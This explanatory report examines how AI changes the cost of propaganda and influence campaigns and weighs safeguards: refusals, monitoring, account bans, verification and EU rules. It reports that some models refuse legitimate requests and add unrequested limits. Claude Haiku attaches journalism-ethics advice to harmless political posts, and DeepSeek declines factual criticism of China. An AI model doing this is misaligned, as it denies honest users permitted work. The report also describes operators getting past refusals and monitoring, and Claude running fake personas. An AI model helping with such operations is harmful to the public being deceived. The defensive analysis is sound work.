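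Better models save more work because more of their drafts are usable and the drafts need less checking. GPT-3 already wrote relevant articles in 16 of 18 attempts in a propaganda experiment that Musser cites. Even if every draft were usable, a worker who checks six times as fast as they write would save only about 83% of the writing time. A campaign has to stop checking to save nearly all of it. Olejnik argues that fully automated production is already within reach, and CopyCop's operators were already publishing without checking.

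### What the saving is worth to a whole campaign

Suppose a campaign spends a share s of its budget on content and the rest on distribution. If AI cuts the cost of content by a fraction r, what used to cost $1 now costs 1 − s × r dollars, so the same budget buys

1 ÷ (1 − s × r)

times as much campaign.

| Share of budget spent on content (s) | AI cuts content costs by 70% | AI makes content free |
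|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.16 times as much | 1.25 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.54 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 0.8 | 2.27 times as much | 5 times as much |

If content takes a fifth of the budget, even free content enlarges the campaign by only a quarter.

Few campaigns publish their budgets. According to a press report that Musser cites, the Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million in 2014 and set aside half of it in cash, probably to pay its 600 employees. If all of that cash went on content, then content's share of spending, s, was 0.5, and AI could at most have doubled the size of the operation. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 on each conversation they obtained through Meta advertisements, including five cents for the model. If the model had been free, the same money would have bought 1.4% more conversations.

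The formula assumes that a campaign needs content and distribution in fixed proportion, such as one leaflet per letterbox. But many campaigns can reuse their content. A campaign has to make a video only once, so it can put all the savings into showing the video. If the campaign has $1,000 and the video used to cost $800, cutting that cost by 70% raises the money left for showings from $200 to $760. That is 3.8 times as much, while the formula gives 2.27.

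On some platforms, posting content also brings distribution. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that uses free AI tools, drew 3 million views on TikTok with just 13 accounts before the platform demoted them, according to WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Some of the views may have been fake, but 230,000 per account is far more than the Rudnev pages got. Where a platform judges each video separately, the formula understates how many views cheap content can get.

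The formula overstates the gain when a channel has no one left to reach. Prolific was the cheapest source of conversations for Chen and colleagues, but it has only around 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes, and after that, a campaign could not use the money it saved on content to reach anyone new there.

The formula does not apply to many small actors, because they had no campaign to enlarge. A group with $500 that needs a $2,000 translation cannot publish anything until the price falls. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI persuasion, argues that lower costs will let small political groups use AI persuasion tools at scale, including in local council elections. This is a prediction, not a measured result, but it describes a real gain that a calculation based on existing budgets misses.

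### Campaigns short of distribution

The best way to tell which input a campaign lacked is to see what happened when it got more of one input while the others stayed the same. CopyCop used a language model to produce many more articles, but hardly anyone promoted them. Rybar posted six tweets generated from one prompt, and their views probably depended mostly on which account posted them. More text would have added little to either operation.

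The Rudnev pages and the Malaysian platform's 1,000 accounts had the same problem, and so did the abolitionists in the South.

Buying fake views does not give a campaign a real audience. At the prices Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found in 2025, €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X, about as many as the best tweet from Rybar, a network with 1.4 million subscribers, received. These campaigns lacked real people who would look at a message and pass it on, and neither fake views nor a language model can supply them.

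### Campaigns short of writing, skill or staff

AI helped most when someone else supplied the audience or the campaign did not need one. The operators of "Bogus Bylines" mainly lacked convincing English, and the residents who use Objector mainly lack expertise. Team Mirai did not have enough staff to answer its voters, and many petition campaigns do not have enough to contact their sympathisers.

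The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written by people. Someone at the company has to read a complaint, so better wording can directly improve the result. A letter to a council works in much the same way, although the council may have less freedom to grant the request.

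Hacking gains the most from AI, because skilled labour makes up nearly all of its cost. Bengio and colleagues describe an attacker who used AI for 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion and left only the critical decisions to people. If labour were the whole cost, the formula would give five to ten intrusions for the effort one used to take. The hacktivist's 14 break-ins are consistent with a gain of that size. But Phineas Fisher did serious damage without AI, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes Anthropic's cases as cheaper versions of existing attacks.

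Public comments are a mixed case. A model could have written more varied comments for the net neutrality student, but it could not have supplied real people behind the names. The South Coast campaign needed a large contact list to find real people.

When AI removes one shortage, it tends to expose another. "Bogus Bylines" got into print but drew little reaction, and Team Mirai could answer its voters but ran out of candidates. Small actors usually have several shortages, so AI helps them only until they reach the next one.

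### Campaigns short of demand, organisation or trust

Some campaigns had enough text and enough readers but still had little effect. Boris found no market for invented stories among Sanders supporters, and the MEK's operation got a low rating even though the group has its own broadcast channels. Demand can also help a campaign, and Team Mirai's tax policy probably won it more votes than its chatbot did.

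Other campaigns lacked organisation. The German peasants could print their demands but could not defeat the lords' armies, and VK could not keep the Russian protests going after 2011. Khomeini's mosques gave him an organisation as well as an audience, so it is hard to say how much the cassettes would have achieved without the mosques.

Trust is harder to observe. Thomas Blarer argued with his neighbours in Konstanz, while the Rudnev campaign's comments came from strangers. People might eventually come to trust AI through long conversations, but participants in the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot came to see it as more biased.

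### What each side can still argue

Sceptics can point to evidence that writing was not propagandists' main shortage. Two Six Technologies found that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026. If operators had mainly lacked writing, they would probably have used AI to post far more. Rybar expected its clients to pay for distribution, and Bengio and colleagues judge that distributing content often costs more than generating it. The accounts may also have posted less because that looks more human and is harder for platforms to catch, but this would still mean that their operators cared more about keeping the accounts than about writing more.

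The best reply is that AI replaces staff as well as producing text. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help spread state propaganda, describes slow manual production, which required large budgets and staff, as the historical limit on such operations. People also had to run the accounts, which is why The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) calls traditional bot farms labour-intensive. No small actor could afford the staff of a Chinese police operation that, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* (2026), employed hundreds of operators to run thousands of fake accounts.

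AI has already taken over some of this work. An influence-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 used Claude to run 100 personas, which interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). Claude also decided when the personas would comment, like or share, according to the technology site Candid.Technology. In June 2026, OpenAI described accounts, probably run from China, that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

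AI can cut much more of an operation's budget if it replaces staff as well as writing. Suppose an operation spends 20% of its money on writing, 50% on people who run accounts and 30% on advertisements. If AI saves 70% on writing alone, the budget buys 1.16 times as much. If it also saves 70% on the account staff, the budget buys 1.96 times as much. Musser's warning that accounts often cost more than content therefore supports both sides, because cheaper text alone saves little but an agent able to run the accounts would save a lot.

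The gain is larger still when AI replaces people who persuade. The professional canvassers in the British experiments cost about £33 (more than $40) per conversation, and finding a stranger to talk to cost Chen and colleagues $3.63. Together, these figures put a conversation at about $44 with a canvasser and $3.68 with a chatbot, so the same money buys about twelve times as many chatbot conversations. This assumes that strangers are equally willing to talk to either, which nobody has tested at scale.

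AI might also make distribution easier. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* argues that developers could train models to write text that gets past moderation filters, and that this would hurt smaller platforms that rely on reading the text most. Large platforms also check a user's internet address and behaviour, which better writing does not change.

Cheaper staff will not help every small actor. A movement with 500 committed volunteers has long been able to hold thousands of patient conversations with voters, which a rich party without volunteers could not easily buy. If a chatbot can hold those conversations for five cents each, the rich party can pay for advertisements that bring people to it, and the movement loses one of its few advantages. A lone activist has no such advantage to lose and stands to gain more, provided that people are willing to start a conversation with the chatbot.

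## What follows for safeguards

Goldstein and colleagues, who gave a detailed early warning about AI propaganda, also list possible defences in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They reason that a propagandist needs a model that writes realistic text, access to that model, a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it. Defenders can therefore try to influence how developers build models, who can use them, how content spreads and how people judge it. They rate each measure on whether it is technically possible, whether the companies and governments concerned would adopt it, what harm it might do and how much difference it would make. They find that no measure does well on all four criteria.

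The listed measures are meant for covert operations, but most also affect honest campaigners, who use the same models, social media platforms and comment forms.

### How developers build models

Developers could try to make a model's output traceable, for example by altering the training data in ways people cannot notice, so that the model leaves a statistical trace in whatever it produces. Researchers at Meta did this for images by altering as little as 1% of the training data. Text is harder, because a social media post has too few words to carry a reliable trace. The method would also work only if nearly every developer took part, since propagandists could switch to a model without the trace.

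Governments could limit access to the chips that train and run models, as the United States did in October 2022 with its export controls on China. These controls may slow the training of very large models, but they do not affect someone like Dougan, whose model runs on a single graphics card.

Making models more accurate would have changed little in these cases, because successful propaganda usually builds on something true. CopyCop slanted real news stories, and the French agency LKM had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Goldstein and colleagues warned that a truthful model might be more persuasive. The British experiments gave this some support, since telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive.

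### Refusals

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. According to OpenAI, the plan's six parts included negative comments about Takaichi, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

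At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. The report named a hashtag that OpenAI's investigators found on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described a police operation with hundreds of staff and its own copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

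The campaign reached almost nobody. A month after it began, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The removals probably hurt the campaign more than the refusal did, although new accounts with no followers would have struggled anyway.

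A refusal might stop someone with less determination and fewer colleagues, but that person can also try another model. *InfoOps Bench* tests how often models comply. Each week its software collects about a million items from outlets linked to Russia, China and Iran, picks out claims that would do harm if many people believed them, and samples 50. It asks each model to write a post promoting each claim, using four prompts that range from a bare request to one that casts the model as a news influencer. Another model judges the answers, counting a post as compliance if it repeats the claim or makes it more harmful. As a control, the researchers asked for posts about harmless facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

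The test covered 17 models in July 2026. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Developer | Complied with propaganda claims | Complied with harmless political claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 9.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 13.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 44.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 63.8% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 78.3% | 97% |
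| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 90.7% | 96% |

Some models that complied did more harm than others. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but it weakened the claim in 35% of its answers and never made a claim worse. Ministral 14B added invented details or sources in 62% of its answers. The researchers tested only English prompts and expect models to comply more often in other languages.

An operator needs only one model that will comply, and anyone can download Gemma or Ministral. Olejnik ran the main experiments of his simulated influence operation on Gemma 4 31B, so no AI company could have monitored them. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* reports that eight leading models varied widely in how easily they could be misused, with vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%. Refusals by the most careful companies' models therefore mostly push propagandists to other models.

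Refusals also affect honest users. Part of Claude Haiku's good score comes from caution about political posts in general, since it often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless ones. Some Chinese models avoid particular subjects. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of requests for posts that criticized China using well-documented facts, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. A Chinese exile movement that chose this model because it is free would have trouble getting it to write much of what the movement has to say.

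### Monitoring and bans

AI companies can also watch for abuse and close accounts. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* estimates what this costs a propagandist. After a ban, a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to open a new account, which costs about $6.84 in wages on average. The expected cost of bans for each draft is

cost of one ban × chance that a draft leads to a ban

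With the middle values in Musser's model, generating and checking a draft costs about 7 cents. Bans add 0.7 cents if one draft in 1,000 leads to a ban, and 7 cents if one in 100 does, which doubles the cost. If one in ten does, bans add 68 cents, and writing posts by hand is cheaper, at 36 cents each.

This calculation assumes that the propagandist has no other model. Musser also considered a propagandist who could download a model 90% as good as the monitored one. In that case, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, because the propagandist would switch models before paying more. That is less than 2.5 cents a post, or $25 for an activist who wants 1,000 posts.

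The strongest argument for monitoring is that AI companies may notice an operation earlier than anyone else. Social media companies usually see it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic says it can see operators planning a campaign and choosing targets, and that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. In September 2026, for example, it disclosed that a pro-government operator in Kenya had prepared fake grassroots posts for an election due in 2027. If early bans are common, some operations in the threat reports may have low Breakout ratings because a company stopped them, not only because they lacked distribution.

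It is hard to say how much difference safeguards make. The LKM network had already published thousands of articles, and most of those that Anthropic identified had drawn little engagement. Operators also adapt. When Claude refused some requests from the Malaysian election platform, its operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. The man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects him to open more. Once operators move to their own servers, as Dougan did, Anthropic can no longer monitor them.

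Monitoring is more useful against hacking, because the best models matter more there. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against it. The hacktivist who broke into 14 organisations used less capable Claude models through stolen access keys, so quicker detection of stolen keys might have interrupted the campaign. But software that helps attackers through each step of an intrusion is already free to download, and it will work better as open-weight models improve.

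### Accounts and advertisements

At the distribution stage, the cheapest intervention may be to limit access to the phone numbers that fake accounts need. Many vendors sell cheap virtual numbers, but platforms now recognise and block many of them. Numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers, but vendors need large banks of phones, known as "SIM farms", to use them. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, according to the University of Cambridge.

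Verifying the 200 invented neighbours in the incinerator example would cost $52 at the average American price and $986 at the Japanese price. The higher price might put off a lone resident but not the clients of the Malaysian platform. A law in one country also has limited effect, because a campaign on Facebook or X can use accounts registered elsewhere. Vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts for other people, but vendors in Russia still sell numbers from other countries.

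Platforms could go further and require proof that a person is behind each account, such as a live video, a fingerprint or an occasional test. This would hurt operations that use software to open accounts and post directly. It would not have stopped CopyCop, which used websites and influencers, or "Dark Clark", whose forged message to schools went by email. The Internet Research Agency could have paid people to pass the tests. Goldstein and colleagues add that passing a check might make a fake account more credible. The Pentagon hoax suggests they are right, since people took its blue check as a sign that it came from a news organisation.

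Platforms can also remove fake accounts after they appear, and AI companies can help find them. A platform sends suspicious posts to an AI company, which compares them with saved copies of what its model wrote. Operators can avoid an exact match by changing a few words, but some don't. OpenAI found six of Rybar's seven tweets on X, word for word. With X's help, it might have found other accounts that posted the same user's text. The method doesn't cover encrypted services such as WhatsApp or text from self-hosted models.

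Olejnik argues that defenders should concentrate on detecting campaigns and the accounts and servers behind them instead of restricting access to models. One sign to look for is the unusual consistency of AI personas, but looking for it could also flag real activists, some of whom have made the same argument in the same words for years.

Platforms can publish a record of each advertisement and who paid for it. Such a record would have let reporters see Rally Forge's Facebook advertising while the campaign was running. But the platform has to check who the payer is. The NATO centre's researchers bought their advertisements through fake accounts, so a record of the names on those accounts would not have shown who was paying.

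### Editors and public officials

The operations that got furthest in 2025 and 2026 mostly did so because an editor or an official accepted something without checking who had sent it. An image search and an email to the University of Bergen would have exposed "Dr Manuel Godsin", and checks on new contributors would have made "Bogus Bylines" much harder. A small newsroom may not have time to check everyone, but it can check each new contributor once.

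Some honest writers, including exiles with family at home, need a pseudonym. An editor can privately confirm such a writer's identity and publish the work under the pseudonym. The writer has to trust the editor, which is a risk, but a much smaller one than publishing under their real name.

Agencies could email each person who submits a public comment and count the comment only after the person clicks a link. A US government study found that, at some agencies, up to 30% of the people whose email addresses came with comments said they had not written the comments. Confirmation would catch most comments sent under a real person's name and email address. In Southern California, it would have shown how many of the 20,000 emails people had really sent. It would not have stopped the student in the net neutrality case, because a program can click links sent to disposable addresses.

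Officials can also give less weight to the number of comments they receive, as English councils are supposed to do with planning objections, so that sending many forged copies brings no advantage. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, has so far chosen not to propose sweeping changes to public comment, partly because AI may help more people take part.

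### How readers judge what they see

Schools and public bodies can teach people to check claims, and some evidence suggests this helps them tell real news from false. Lessons on spotting fake accounts become outdated sooner, because they often point to repetitive posts or a lack of personal detail, which a language model can easily avoid. Telling people that any account might be a bot can also backfire, because they may dismiss real opponents as fake. That would hurt small actors in particular, since strangers have no reason beyond a new group's accounts to believe that it is real.

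Cameras and editing programs can attach a record of where a file came from and how it was edited, and platforms can display that record. This could have helped with CopyCop's staged videos, if viewers had learned to distrust footage without a record. It doesn't help with text, because anyone can copy and paste text without the record.

Readers can also ask an AI model to check a claim. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 pointed out problems in about 81% of its answers, even without web access, while Ministral 14B did so in under 4%. Such checks help only people who are already suspicious enough to ask.

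### Rules and institutions in December 2026

Companies in the European Union that make or use AI have had to label authentic-looking AI content since 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Article 50 of the AI Act sets duties for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Providers must mark output so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Private, non-professional use is exempt.

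The rule therefore places little burden on honest groups. A small party probably complies if someone reads an AI-drafted leaflet before the party publishes it under its own name. Covert operators will ignore the rule, and if a careless editor publishes their text, it may not need a label, because the outlet takes responsibility for it. As a result, voters will learn more from labels about honest campaigns than about dishonest ones.

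The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that a 2026 revision of the Act kept its main provisions. The revision delayed some requirements and simplified the obligations of smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists harmful AI-based manipulation and deception among nine banned practices. That ban has applied since February 2025. It covers only manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that argues for a candidate.

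Other European laws deal with distribution. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and to keep a searchable public record of advertisements. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue check misled users and its advertising record was inadequate. Since October 2025, another law has required political advertisements to state who paid for them. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This closed the channel to covert buyers and also to small parties that depended on it to reach strangers. A governing party can still reach voters through television interviews and its millions of followers.

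In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, closed the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, and announced cuts to the intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States the same year, and X dismissed many of its moderation staff after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The government teams are hard to replace because governments can obtain evidence that companies cannot, such as the documents that linked Dougan to Russian military intelligence.

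Companies and private researchers still exchange tips. Anthropic traced the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner, and it gives other companies the web addresses and account details it finds. Each company decides what, if anything, to pass on. Sharing also puts honest groups at risk, because one company's mistake could lead several platforms to close a group's accounts.

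### What safeguards cost honest small actors

Small actors depend more than large ones on anonymity and low-cost ways to reach people. In 2011 Russia's security service asked Pavel Durov to block opposition groups on VK. If VK had held a verified identity for every user, the agency could have asked for the members' names as well. Requiring photo ID for SIM cards makes fake accounts more expensive in Japan, but in a repressive state it lets the police identify each phone's owner. Anyone with the power to hold back suspicious political material can also use that power against an unpopular cause, as Southern postmasters did with abolitionist mail in 1835.

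The best safeguard depends on what an operator lacks and is using AI, money or other people to obtain.

| What the operator lacks | Example | Safeguard that fits | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writing | "Bogus Bylines" | Editors confirm who each contributor is | Writers who need a pseudonym |
| People to run accounts | Malaysian election platform | More expensive phone numbers, removal of fake accounts | People who cannot safely show ID |
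| Real names for comments | The 2017 net neutrality comments | Confirmation by email | Commenters who give up at the extra step |
| Hacking skill | The hacktivist with Claude | Monitoring by AI companies, protection of access keys | Security staff whose work resembles an attack |
| An audience it can buy | Rally Forge | Public records of who paid for advertisements | Small parties, if platforms stop selling political advertisements |
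| An audience it can borrow | CopyCop's staged stories | Public exposure of the influencers and their backers | Few honest campaigns |
| Staff to answer voters | Team Mirai | A notice that the voter is talking to an AI | Almost nobody |

Checks by editors and agencies seem to offer the most protection for the least burden. They work whichever model wrote the text, and they affect only people who want a newspaper's readers or an official's attention. Requiring proof of identity for every social media account would do more against swarms of fake accounts, but it would affect everyone who posts. A council employee who opposes a planned incinerator could confirm her email address to the planning office at little risk, but she might leave the town's Facebook group if she had to show her passport to stay in it.
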